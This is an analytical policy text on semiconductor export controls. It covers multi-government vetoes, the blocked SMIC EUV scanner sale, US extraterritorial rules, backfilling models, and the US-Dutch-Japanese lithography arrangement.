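Most products combine the two patterns. Immersion DUV scanners come from ASML and from Nikon of Japan, so a buyer has two routes. Suppose that two governments can each block the Dutch machine and only a third can block the Japanese machine. If each government refuses independently with probability 0.9, the Dutch route is closed with probability 0.99 and both routes are closed with probability 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. More vetoes over the Dutch machine could not raise this above 0.9, because the Japanese route would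 still be open with probability 0.1. Adding a veto to the route with fewer vetoes would be more effective.

### Why refusals are not independent

Governments' export-control decisions are not independent of one another, because governments share intelligence, come under pressure from the same ally and watch what the others do. In January 2025 the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, said that the Biden administration had pushed very hard over ASML's exports and that he expected the same from Donald Trump, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025). The official Dutch position is that the controls of September 2024 were national decisions made on national-security grounds, according to a ministerial answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house. They may have been national decisions and still have been made under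 pressure that other governments also faced.

The table shows the same three governments under different assumptions. In the middle column, they act as a bloc half the time and independently the other half.

| | Always independent | As a bloc half the time | Always as a bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every part essential | 0.999 | 0.9495 | 0.9 |
| Suppliers are substitutes | 0.729 | 0.8145 | 0.9 |

Coordination among governments helps when suppliers are substitutes, which is the usual case for diplomacy, but when every part is essential, it removes most of the extra security that several vetoes seem to offer. If the Dutch and Japanese governments both refuse because Washington asks them to, a change of mind in Washington could end both refusals at once. Counting vetoes therefore requires asking whether each government would still refuse if the others stopped.

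One government's refusal can also make the next government less likely to refuse, because when one country's firms leave a market, the sale becomes more valuable to their foreign rivals. CSIS's account of the 2023 deal between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands describes this danger. With American toolmakers barred from China, Dutch and Japanese firms might have found a monopoly there worth the cost of developing new products. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. In such a market, the 0.9 in the example would be too high.

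### Why one government cannot release a sale

When each government controls an essential part, a sale goes ahead only if all of them permit it. In the example with independent decisions, that happens one time in a thousand. A government with an unrelated grievance can hold up a sale that all the others support.

In October 2023, the United States extended its controls to ASML's Twinscan NXT:1930Di, an immersion DUV machine, if it contained American-made parts. ASML then needed an American licence for a machine that Dutch rules allowed it to export, as The Next Web (2023) reported, and Dutch members of parliament raised the matter with their government. The Netherlands could still stop a sale by itself but could no longer permit one alone. This helps explain Dutch objections to American legislation. In *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (Sjoerdsma, 2026), the trade minister told parliament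 that each country is responsible for its own laws and that Dutch policy is to judge every application on its merits.

A government can also revoke a licence before the supplier delivers. ASML had Dutch licences to ship advanced DUV machines to China until new restrictions took effect in January 2024. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) says the Dutch government partially revoked a licence for two models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. Capital Brief's *US pressured chip equipment provider to halt China exports* reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, ASML cancelled some shipments at the request of American officials. Both accounts may be true. A supplier that depends on American parts and customers has reason to heed requests from the US government even when it holds a valid licence.

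### The scanner that SMIC ordered

Nikkei Asian Review reported that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered an EUV scanner from ASML in April 2018. ASML has never named the customer. The Dutch government granted an export licence, and American officials began a campaign to stop the sale. The fullest public account is Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, which relies largely on unnamed sources familiar with the effort.

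Washington first looked for a way to block the sale itself. The de minimis threshold for China was then 25% of a product's value, and Kaag told parliament that only controlled American parts count towards it. For a $150 million machine, that came to $37.5 million. The Commerce Department audited the scanner, and one of Reuters' sources said that it fell below the threshold. This fits Nikkei's figure of a fifth of the components for the Connecticut plant, although their share of the value may differ. Most of the parts came from Europe, according to *ASML looks to future as focus falls on China-US tension* (2020), from the trade publication Optics.org.

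American officials tried to persuade the Dutch in at least four rounds of talks. Defence officials from the two countries met at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019 to discuss the security risks. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale during a visit to the Netherlands in June 2019. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, a deputy national security adviser raised the matter with Dutch officials, and Rutte received a classified intelligence report on what China might gain from the technology.

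The licence had already expired, unused, on 30 June. A renewal normally takes up to eight weeks, but the Dutch foreign ministry's public database showed no new licence in that period. ASML had planned to deliver the scanner at the end of 2019, so the expiry was enough to stop the delivery without the government having to announce a refusal. In October 2020, almost 16 months after the expiry, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (Kaag, 2020) still treated the application as pending. The minister gave members of parliament the details only in a confidential annex.

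Accounts of who stopped the sale differ. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) credited "U.S. rules imposed in 2019", which is hard to reconcile with the audit Reuters described. If Washington had had such a rule, it would not have needed to lobby Rutte. One of Nikkei's sources said ASML itself had held back the delivery to avoid upsetting the American government. According to South China Morning Post's *Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports delayed China order is due to*, ASML denied that pressure was the reason and said it was waiting for a licence. Whatever ASML wanted, it could not legally ship the scanner after June without a new licence.

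The decision legally belonged to the Dutch government. A foreign ministry spokeswoman told Reuters that the government had sovereign discretion over such licences, and according to an opinion piece in the Dutch business newspaper FD, almost every party in parliament agreed that the Netherlands decided for itself. But the Netherlands had granted the licence about a year earlier. The American campaign is the best-documented change in between, and it probably changed the outcome. It is less clear whether the intelligence convinced Dutch ministers that the sale was dangerous or whether they feared the consequences of going ahead. The United States could hurt ASML economically if the government granted the licence, according to the FD piece. China was pressing for the sale, and its ambassador warned that the dispute could damage relations with the Netherlands, as DutchNews.nl (2020) reported.

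Whether a government can veto a sale or only influence it matters when designing a control. If Rutte's government had renewed the licence, the United States would have had no direct way to stop the shipment under its laws at the time. The scanner contained essential parts from at least three countries, but only one government had shown that it could refuse the sale. If that government refuses nine times out of ten, the arithmetic above gives a 0.9 probability of blocking the sale. Treating three supplier countries as each able to refuse would overstate that probability as 0.999.

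The US government still has to lobby the Dutch government over sales of some machines. In April 2026 the chairman of the House China committee asked the secretary of state to take up ASML's plans to ship certain DUV machines to China that autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026). For EUV systems, however, ASML's report for 2025 lists both American and Dutch law among those that require it to have export licences, so a Dutch licence alone would no longer be enough.

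## What one government can achieve alone

In 2019 the United States had no legal power to stop ASML from shipping an EUV scanner to China, because American parts made up too little of the machine's value. BIS has since rewritten its rules so that some foreign machines need an American licence if they contain a single American chip, or a chip from a factory that uses American tools. Such rules let a government block sales by firms in countries that never agreed to the control. How much it achieves depends on whether those firms comply, and on how much of the lost supply can be replaced by firms beyond its reach.

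### How American rules reach foreign-made goods

The de minimis rule depends on how much of a product's value comes from controlled American parts. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a share above 25% brings the product under American rules for most destinations, including China, and a share above 10% does so for a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran. A European firm could therefore sell a $100 million machine with $15 million of controlled American parts to China without an American licence, but would need one to sell it to Iran.

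For some products, the threshold for American content is zero. BIS set it there in October 2023 for certain immersion DUV scanners bound for advanced fabs, and so required American licences for ASML machines that Dutch rules allowed the company to export. The rule does not apply if the exporting country has put the scanner on its own control list, and BIS notes in a footnote that Japan did so in July 2023.

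The foreign direct product rule can cover a chip with no American parts, because it depends on how a firm made the product. In *Chips, China and Choke Points*, Steinfeld counts eight versions of the rule, most of them issued since 2018. Each applies only to particular products going to particular places or buyers. According to CSIS, the version BIS aimed at Huawei forced the company's chip design arm, HiSilicon, out of the market for several years.

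BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the October 2022 rule, added one version of the foreign direct product rule for advanced AI chips and another for supercomputers. It also widened an older version for 28 Chinese organisations. If a Chinese company designs an AI chip with American software and orders it from a Taiwanese fab that runs American machines, either the software or the machines would be enough to bring the chip under American rules. A fab that filled the order anyway would risk losing its supply of American machines, and CSIS judged that no advanced fab could do without them.

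BIS also restricts what US persons may do, wherever they work. According to ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*, the term covers citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. It also includes American companies. Older rules generally applied only if US persons knew that their work would contribute to a banned use, such as a missile programme. Since October 2022 they have needed a licence to support the making of advanced chips in China, even if they cannot tell what the chips are for and the equipment is entirely foreign. Steinfeld recounts that within days American toolmakers stopped installing equipment and withdrew their workers from Chinese factories.

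### The December 2024 rules

Under the earlier rules, CSIS explains, a tool that could not go to an advanced Chinese fab from an American factory could still go there from a factory abroad, as long as no US person helped to make, sell, install or service it. BIS found that Chinese buyers were still getting tools this way, and responded with two more versions of the foreign direct product rule in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). One covers the most sensitive tools going to anyone in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The other covers a wider range of tools, but only for certain organisations on the Entity List, of which CSIS counted 16 at the start.

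Two American export rules can reach a foreign-made tool through the chips inside it. For example, a factory in Malaysia might build an etching machine to its own design, with a controller chip that a Taiwanese fab made using an American deposition tool. If the etching machine is of a listed type, that one chip is enough to bring it under the rules. The US Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that every chip comes from a plant with at least one American tool, so an exporter who finds a chip in the machine has to determine whether the rules apply before selling it. Modern chipmaking machines cannot run without chips, so very few listed tools could fall outside the rules.

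BIS also set a zero de minimis threshold for these tools if they contain an American chip. For the wider range of tools, the threshold at first applied only to sales to the listed organisations. By April 2026, BIS had extended it to sales to any plant in China that the exporter knows will use the tool to make advanced logic chips or working memory.

BIS argues in its defence that the same tools already needed a licence when they came from the United States. A foreign government could fairly reply that the Malaysian machine's only connection to the United States is the history of one component.

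However, the rules mostly exempt the largest foreign toolmakers when they ship from their home countries. BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* exempts 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, from certain licence requirements for tools. BIS reasons that their governments belong to bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement and have the authority to control the tools themselves. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore are not on the list, although CSIS reported that Washington had offered exemptions to South Korea and Singapore. The rule for listed organisations is lighter for South Korea, whose exporters generally need an American licence for only one class of tool, and not for that class if their own government has equivalent controls.

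Any country outside the list can free its exporters from the countrywide rule by adopting equivalent controls. The 2022 restrictions on Russia set a precedent, when the Department of Commerce exempted South Korea after it committed to substantially similar controls. In effect, other governments can either control the goods themselves or have their firms apply to BIS. The United States still relies on Dutch and Japanese officials to control the foreign tools that matter most.

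It relied on nobody else for HBM. The American firm Micron had only 9% of the HBM market in 2023, against 53% for SK Hynix and 38% for Samsung, according to CSIS, so a rule for exports from the United States would have achieved almost nothing. BIS therefore applied the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to HBM as well. It defined the controlled product by a ratio:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth / area of the stack

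The US control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) applies above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, so a stack that covers 100 square millimetres is controlled above 200 gigabytes per second. BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. Chinese-owned buyers face a presumption of denial, while companies in China with headquarters in countries such as South Korea or the United States can expect approval. Huawei's best AI processors still depended on Samsung's HBM at the time, and the US government could cut off that supply without a decision from the South Korean government.

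### When other suppliers fill the gap

Without such reach, a government that acts alone risks backfilling, in which suppliers elsewhere take the sales it forbids. In a hypothetical case, a buyer needs 100 tools a year. Firms in country A supply 45, those in B supply 35, those in C supply 15, and domestic makers supply 5. Foreign suppliers that stay in the market can each expand supply by half, but domestic makers cannot expand.

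If only A withholds its tools, B's firms raise their sales from 35 to 52.5 and C's from 15 to 22.5. With the 5 domestic tools, the buyer has 80 and is short by 20. If A and B both withhold their tools, only C's firms can expand, so the buyer gets 22.5 + 5 = 27.5 and is short by 72.5.

| Who withholds | Tools withheld | Replaced by other foreign suppliers | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 15 | 15 | 0 |
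| B | 35 | 30 | 5 |
| A | 45 | 25 | 20 |
| A and B | 80 | 7.5 | 72.5 |
| A, B and C | 95 | 0 | 95 |

B normally sells 35 tools, but by joining A it adds 52.5 to the shortfall, because the buyer also loses the 17.5 extra tools that B would have sold. Acting alone, A's firms give up 45 sales to deny the buyer 20 tools, or 2.25 sales for each tool denied, while A and B together give up about 1.1 sales for each tool denied.

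If B refuses to join, A can try to restrict B's tools through its own extraterritorial rules. As long as B's firms depend on A's technology and comply, the shortfall is again 72.5. If they remove that technology, the shortfall drops back to 20 and A's parts makers lose them as customers.

Backfilling would probably be slower than in this example, because real suppliers would need time to expand and their tools would not be perfect substitutes. But the example holds domestic makers at 5 tools forever, and no government should count on that.

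### How power depends on the share of supply

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) defines a dominant country's power over another as the loss that the other country's firms would suffer if the dominant country cut them off, after they had replaced what they could. That loss is also the most the dominant country could demand for continued supply, because the firms would do better to refuse if it asked for more.

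Part of their formula gives the factor by which the price of a sector's imported inputs rises when the dominant country withholds its share:

price factor = (1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

Here ω is the share of those imports that the country controls, and σ measures how easily buyers can replace one foreign supplier's version with another's. A higher σ means easier replacement. The economists set σ at 6 for goods and most services, and at 1.78 for financial services, which are harder to replace. Applying both values to the invented tool market, and treating all tools as equally expensive, gives these results:

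| Share of imports withheld | Price factor, easy to replace (σ = 6) | Price factor, hard to replace (σ = 1.78) |
|---|---|---|
| 47% (A alone) | 1.14 | 2.3 |
| 84% (A and B) | 1.45 | 10.7 |
| 95% | 1.82 | 47 |

The last few percentage points of market share add the most leverage. If the tools are hard to replace, raising the share from 84% to 95% more than quadruples the price. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), written for the International Monetary Fund, explains that a buyer facing 95% control has almost no other supplier, while at 85% it has enough of an alternative to resist much of the pressure. A coalition therefore gains a lot from recruiting the last sizable supplier, and the buyer can gain a lot from even a fairly small alternative. The paper cites Russia, which developed its own payment system after 2014 and was less exposed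 when financial sanctions came in 2022.

These price factors are illustrations, not estimates for lithography machines. Clayton and colleagues used 2019 trade data to measure power over whole economies. The United States had less power over China than over any other country they charted, with or without its allies. Large countries can fall back more easily on their own production. The model also describes coercion, where supply continues if the target gives in. The October 2022 controls were meant to deny China a capability, and the United States did not offer to restore supply in return for any concession.

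In one theoretical model, countries that expect coercion subsidise home-grown alternatives, which erodes the dominant country's power. If the dominant country can credibly limit its demands, for instance by submitting to the rules of an international organisation, fewer countries subsidise alternatives, and it can end up with more power. There is some evidence that countries react to coercion this way. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyse company earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms had responded to the American chip controls by increasing domestic research and development. But Chinese leaders had wanted an independent chip industry for decades, so American restraint might only have slowed the effort.

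### Japan's controls on South Korea

Japan also acted alone in July 2019, when it began requiring individual licences for exports to South Korea of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (for etching and cleaning wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (for flexible displays). Japanese firms had previously been able to ship these materials under bulk licences that lasted for years. Japan cited weaknesses in South Korea's export controls. South Korea saw the move as retaliation for court rulings ordering Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War.

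Japan approved some shipments within weeks, but South Korean chipmakers did not wait for more approvals. Samsung turned to a supplier in Belgium for photoresist, the South Korean company Soulbrain expanded its production of high-purity hydrogen fluoride, and the South Korean government funded domestic materials firms. These steps, along with some Japanese suppliers' decisions to move production to South Korea, helped the chipmakers avoid a shutdown.

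Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, when the two countries' leaders met in Tokyo. South Korea had just proposed to compensate the forced labour victims through a South Korean foundation, and it withdrew its complaint at the World Trade Organization. By then Japanese makers of hydrogen fluoride had lost much of their South Korean business, though South Korea still bought most of its photoresist from Japan.

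If Tokyo wanted its controls to change South Korea's position on forced labour, they probably contributed little, since the change took almost four years and a new South Korean president. South Korea could escape the controls more easily than China could expect to, because it was on good terms with every other supplier country and none of them joined Japan.

### The case for moving first

Speed is the best argument for acting alone. BIS can extend the foreign direct product rule without a vote in Congress, Steinfeld explains. US law exempts the agency from most of the usual requirements to consult the public, and courts tend to defer to the government on national security. BIS's controls on chipmaking tools took effect on 7 October 2022, its limits on US persons on 12 October and most of its AI chip rules on 21 October. The public could comment until 12 December, when these rules were already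 in force.

Moving quickly also gives the buyer less time to stockpile. CSIS reported that China was already buying tools far faster than its market needed because it expected controls. Japan's controls on advanced tools came more than nine months after the American ones, which gave Chinese fabs time to buy Japanese tools in place of American ones. If Washington had waited to start jointly with Japan, they could have spent those months buying American tools as well.

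Acting alone also gives exporters one set of definitions and one licensing policy to follow, and no partner can weaken them to protect its own firms. A government can start this way and bring others in later. BIS called its 2022 control on AI chips "unilateral" and committed to replacing it if a multilateral regime adopted a control of its own.

Partners may not appreciate being brought in after one government has already acted. War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023) described the October 2022 US controls as a gamble taken without any other country's support. A major South Korean firm called them "painful", and European officials rebuked Washington for dictating export policy. The article predicted that American chokepoints would weaken over time because foreign firms had a strong commercial reason to replace American suppliers.

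Foreign firms also have a reason to remove American technology from their products, because every American part can give Washington a say over their sales. Under the ordinary de minimis rule, a toolmaker just above the 25% threshold for American content can avoid control by buying a few parts elsewhere. The December 2024 rules make this much harder, because replacing an American chip with a Taiwanese one does not help if the Taiwanese fab uses American tools. The toolmaker would need chips from a fab without American tools, which few firms could arrange today. But a wider rule would create more customers for such a fab if somebody built one.

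Extraterritorial rules put pressure on foreign companies, while diplomacy puts pressure on their governments. In a separate paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger find that pressing firms directly has an advantage, because the dominant country can gain more from a firm's compliance than the firm loses by complying. Pressing the government instead gives up some of that advantage, but the government may be able to control firms that the dominant country cannot reach. In chipmaking, the obvious candidate for such a firm is a toolmaker that has dropped its American suppliers.

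### Loosening without asking anyone

The United States also loosened its controls alone in 2025 and 2026. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended licence requirements for advanced AI chips to much of the world and imposed the first American export control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May, days before companies had to comply. Other governments had no vote on either decision, although the rule would have limited how many chips many of their companies could import.

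The American government changed its policy on Nvidia's sales to China more than once in 2025. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to stay within the American limits, but in April the government told the company that it needed a licence to export the chip to China. In July officials said they would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. By the end of the year President Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that these chips carry a 25% tariff.

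The H200 decision also weakened the HBM controls. Those controls cover memory stacks sold separately. Once the stacks are mounted beside a processor, only the rules for the processor apply. A Chinese company that cannot import HBM for its own AI chips can therefore still get it inside an H200.

This freedom is useful to a government, which can drop a rule that does more harm than good or trade a concession for something it values more. But firms in other countries have planned around the rule. Chatham House argues that Washington's changes unsettle industrial planning, particularly in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, and give other countries a reason to build AI systems that do not depend on the United States. American policy was also inconsistent at home, since members of Congress were trying to tighten chip controls while the president relaxed them.

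The tool example shows how much a partner risks. Suppose A and B are both withholding, the buyer is short by 72.5 tools, and A decides alone to resume sales. A's firms can now sell 67.5 tools, 50% more than before the controls began, and C's firms still sell 22.5. With the 5 domestic tools, the buyer has 95, and the shortfall drops to 5. B's firms sell nothing until B resumes sales too.

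## Negotiating a common control list

The American controls of October 2022 would have lost much of their effect if Dutch and Japanese toolmakers had kept selling to the same Chinese fabs. In late January 2023 the three governments reached an arrangement to prevent this, but they never published it. Outsiders have had to infer its terms from the accounts of unnamed officials and from the national rules that followed. Those rules took effect on different dates, covered different machines and left each government to decide its own exporters' license applications.

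### What each government wanted

According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, Washington mainly wanted the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop their firms from backfilling and to block sales of advanced lithography machines. Their firms had more than 99% of the world market for lithography scanners and similar machines in 2019. People with knowledge of the arrangement told CSIS that it covered both goals.

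In 2021 an American commission on AI and national security had already recommended that all three countries presume denial of export licenses for EUV and immersion DUV lithography machines going to China. By 2023 the United States had shut its own toolmakers out of part of the Chinese market, partly, CSIS explains, to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it refused to bear itself. In December 2022 it also added SMEE, the Chinese lithography company, to its Entity List, which CSIS thinks probably helped win over the other two governments.

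The Dutch and Japanese governments saw China differently. Fischer (2023), in *Silicon Curtain*, observes that Europeans considered Russia a far greater threat than China, while Japan worried about China's military but also had China as its largest trading partner. Tokyo Electron reportedly earned about a quarter of its revenue there. The Japanese government reportedly preferred controls that would send Beijing a clear message and still leave Japanese companies room to trade.

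Dutch trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher said the Netherlands would not copy the American measures "one-to-one". Her letter to parliament of 8 March 2023 gave three aims. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* summarises them as keeping Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, avoiding unwanted long-term dependencies, and maintaining Dutch technological leadership. The last aim is largely commercial, and the June order, which relied on public security, did not mention it.

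All three governments kept quiet about the terms, probably to make Chinese retaliation less likely. The Dutch and Japanese announcements in March 2023 did not name China as a target or mention an agreement with Washington. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because details remained open. This secrecy makes the arrangement hard to assess. CSIS pointed out that the Dutch government could move from judging license applications case by case to presuming denial without publishing the change.

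### Three sets of rules

Neither Japan nor the Netherlands needed a new act of parliament. Japan's trade ministry, METI, amended an ordinance under its foreign trade law. It published a draft on 31 March 2023, took public comments for a month and issued the final text on 23 May. The rules took effect on 23 July, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. In the Netherlands, Schreinemacher could act by ministerial order, although ASML had expected that parliament would have to legislate. Her order appeared in the government gazette on 30 June and took effect on 1 September, 329 days after the American rules.

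The table compares the rules as they first stood. The American column follows CSIS. The Japanese column draws on *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023) and *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (CISTEC, 2023), a summary by a Japanese centre for export-control information. The Dutch column follows the order itself, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023). Overlay is how accurately a scanner lines up a new pattern with the one already on the wafer, and a pellicle is a thin cover that protects a mask.

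| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | October 2022 | 23 July 2023 | 1 September 2023 |
| Items covered | 11 types of advanced tool, and any other tool bound for an advanced fab | 23 types: 11 for deposition, 4 for lithography, 3 for etching, 3 for cleaning, 1 for heat treatment, 1 for inspection | Scanners, three types of deposition tool, EUV pellicles and the machines that make them |
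| Main threshold | Fabs making logic at about 16 nm or below, working memory at 18 nm or below, or storage memory with 128 layers or more | For immersion scanners, a resolution of 45 nm or finer | For immersion scanners, a resolution of 45 nm or finer and an overlay of 1.50 nm or less |
| Scope | Countrywide for the 11 types; for other tools, only fabs making advanced chips; extra limits on named firms | Every destination | Every destination outside the EU |
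| Licensing policy | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned fabs; case by case for many foreign-owned fabs in China | Case by case, reportedly with no presumption of denial | Case by case |
| China named | Yes | No | No |

Japan's rules were stricter than the American ones in some respects. CISTEC compared Japan's 11 deposition entries with the American equipment list of October 2022. One entry covered at least 95% of the American list, and the other ten described tools that were not on it. An American company could therefore sell some of those tools to an older Chinese fab without a licence, while a Japanese company needed one. BIS added more types of equipment to the American list a year later in *Export controls on semiconductor manufacturing items*.

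The American rules were stricter than the allies' about buyers and citizens' work. Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the allies would not restrict their citizens' work for advanced Chinese fabs, list Chinese chip firms by name, or specifically control the making of chip tools in China. Dutch and Japanese companies could therefore supply items and services that their American competitors could not. The lack of limits on citizens matters most for servicing machines that Chinese fabs already own.

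Japan's rules do not name China, but they treat Chinese buyers less favourably than buyers in many other places. Japan offers simplified bulk licences for exports to 42 countries and territories, including Taiwan and Singapore. For about 160 others, including China, exporters generally need a separate licence for each sale. Nakagawa and colleagues note one exception, a bulk licence for repeated sales to the same established customer. The trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said the measure was not an embargo and that Japan might approve exports that raised no military concern. He also denied that Japan was following the United States.

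### ASML's older immersion machines

The Japanese and Dutch rules define a scanner's resolution as the smallest half-pitch it could print in one exposure, which is about 36 nanometres for an immersion machine. Older "dry" machines project through air, so their numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 and their resolution is at least 48 nanometres. A limit of 45 nanometres therefore separates the two types. Japan added no further criterion, so its rules covered every immersion scanner, including Nikon's.

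Under the Dutch overlay limit, ASML needed a licence to export the NXT:2000i and later immersion machines, but not the 1970i and 1980i, which align patterns a little less accurately.

Alignment, or overlay, matters because of multi-patterning. By splitting a layer into two exposures at the limit of immersion lithography, a fab can make lines about 18 nanometres wide. An error of 1.5 nanometres is 8% of that width, and an error of 2.4 nanometres is 13%. The less accurate machine will probably spoil more chips, but there is no physical cutoff at 1.5 nanometres beyond which a machine becomes useless for advanced work, so any overlay threshold is a compromise between blocking advanced production and allowing ordinary trade.

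From September 2023, a Chinese fab could still buy ASML's older 1980i models without a Dutch licence. The US government partly closed this gap in October by requiring its own licences for sales of these models to advanced fabs. ASML then had to apply for Dutch licences for its newer machines and US licences for some sales of its older ones. According to Verdict's *Export control over ASML tools to return to Dutch Government*, the company struggled to keep up with the separate requirements.

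On 6 September 2024 the new trade minister, Reinette Klever, extended the Dutch order to scanners with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. The American rule exempts machines that the exporting country lists itself, so the Dutch government took over licensing of the 1970i and 1980i the next day. ASML (2024) said this would harmonise how governments issue licences. Verdict reports that the Dutch government adopted American wording in the order's lithography passages.

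Klever gave security as her reason. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the government said it now considered the older machines relevant to advanced chips with military uses. That may well be true, but the change also settled a dispute over sovereignty that Dutch members of parliament had raised.

The change probably widened the control but may have softened it. The American requirement had applied only to advanced fabs, whereas the Dutch one covers every buyer outside the EU, including fabs that make older chips. But the United States presumes denial for advanced Chinese-owned fabs, while Dutch officials judge each application separately. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) forecast only nine applications at first and five a year after that.

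### What allied law allows

Differences in national law explain some of the mismatch. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* found that the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can generally control chips and chipmaking tools that are not on an international list. None has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Their laws on services cover work connected with weapons of mass destruction, but unlike the United States, these governments do not count advanced chipmaking as such work.

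In the EU, the European Commission handles trade policy for the whole bloc and can amend the common list of goods that need an export licence. National authorities decide on licence applications, and each member state can add goods to its own list. In September 2025 the Commission added ASML's newer immersion machines to the common list, effective 15 November. The 1970i and 1980i class stayed on the Dutch list, as Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) sets out.

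The common list matters because the Dutch order covers only exports from the Netherlands to places outside the EU. A firm could move a 1980i to another member state, usually without a licence, and later export it from there under that country's rules. For the newer models, every member state must now require an export licence, though each still makes its own licensing decisions.

Germany has the same powers as the Netherlands over its own direct exports, but not over finished scanners. Neither country has a counterpart to the Entity List, because EU countries have to use sanctions law to restrict named firms.

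Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can restrict named buyers, but their powers are narrower than Washington's. Japan's list, for example, covers only organisations involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. South Korea has also used a law protecting industrial technology to stop transfers to mainland China that would harm its companies' competitiveness, even without a direct security reason. Taiwan limits its citizens' and firms' support for China's chip industry through rules outside its export-control system. It also publicly agreed to help enforce the American foreign direct product rule in 2022 and 2023, although it was not one of the three parties to the January arrangement.

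Weak legal powers therefore only partly excuse weak controls. CSIS gives equal attention to governments' willingness to act and their capacity to enforce controls. The Dutch and Japanese governments already had the powers they used in 2023, so the time they took was largely due to politics and procedure.

### What Chinese fabs bought in the meantime

Chinese fabs used that time to buy equipment. A Financial Times analysis of customs data, which CSIS cites, put China's imports of chipmaking equipment at $5 billion in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most came from the Netherlands and Japan. Stockpiling doesn't account for all of the extra $2.1 billion, because Chinese fabs were expanding anyway and the total includes tools that no government had restricted. But the timing is consistent with stockpiling, since the Japanese rules took effect in late July and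 the Dutch rules in September.

Chinese customers kept buying after the Dutch rules took effect because ASML held licences to ship some advanced machines until January 2024. China's imports of Dutch chipmaking equipment rose tenfold in November 2023, according to South China Morning Post's *European Union not in 'Champions League' of economic security, ASML rep says*. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese customers accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* reports that they bought €2.79 billion worth in the third quarter of 2024, about half of the company's sales.

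The negotiations were only part of the problem. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. More than half therefore arrived after all three countries' rules were in force. Some may have come under old licences, but most were probably older or less advanced models that the rules still allowed ASML and its competitors to sell. Stopping those sales would have required a wider list or more licence refusals, because starting the same rules a year earlier would still have allowed them.

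Advance notice also helps both exporters and their foreign buyers. Schreinemacher published her order two months before it took effect, saying that companies needed time to adapt, and Chinese buyers got the same two months. In September 2024 the Dutch government gave one day's notice, after involving the industry in its preparations, and explained that this would spare companies considerable disadvantage. A government can therefore consult its exporters without giving foreign buyers a long warning, if the consultation stays confidential.

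### Parallel rules without a joint decision

In the weak sense of "multilateral", a control is multilateral if several governments apply the same restriction. The 2023 rules nearly met this standard for the newest lithography machines, but not for the 1970i and 1980i. The Dutch change of 2024 brought the lists closer together, but licensing policies still differ. A Chinese fab could face near-certain refusal in Washington but an uncertain outcome in Tokyo or The Hague.

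The arrangement is not multilateral on the strong reading. The three governments set up no joint body, and nothing they have published obliges any of them to get the others' consent before changing a list or approving a sale. They also made later changes separately. The Netherlands added measuring and inspection tools in April 2025, and Japan added further critical and emerging technologies in May, according to METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025). Such changes may follow private consultation, but each government can still reverse its own.

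American law provides one check on the Dutch. If the Netherlands took the 1980i off its list, the exemption from the American rule would end, and ASML would again need American licences to sell the model to advanced Chinese fabs. But the exemption depends on whether the exporting country lists the machine, so the Dutch government could keep the 1980i on its list and approve every licence application without triggering the American rule. The Netherlands has no similar rule that would apply to American etching machines if Washington relaxed its own controls.

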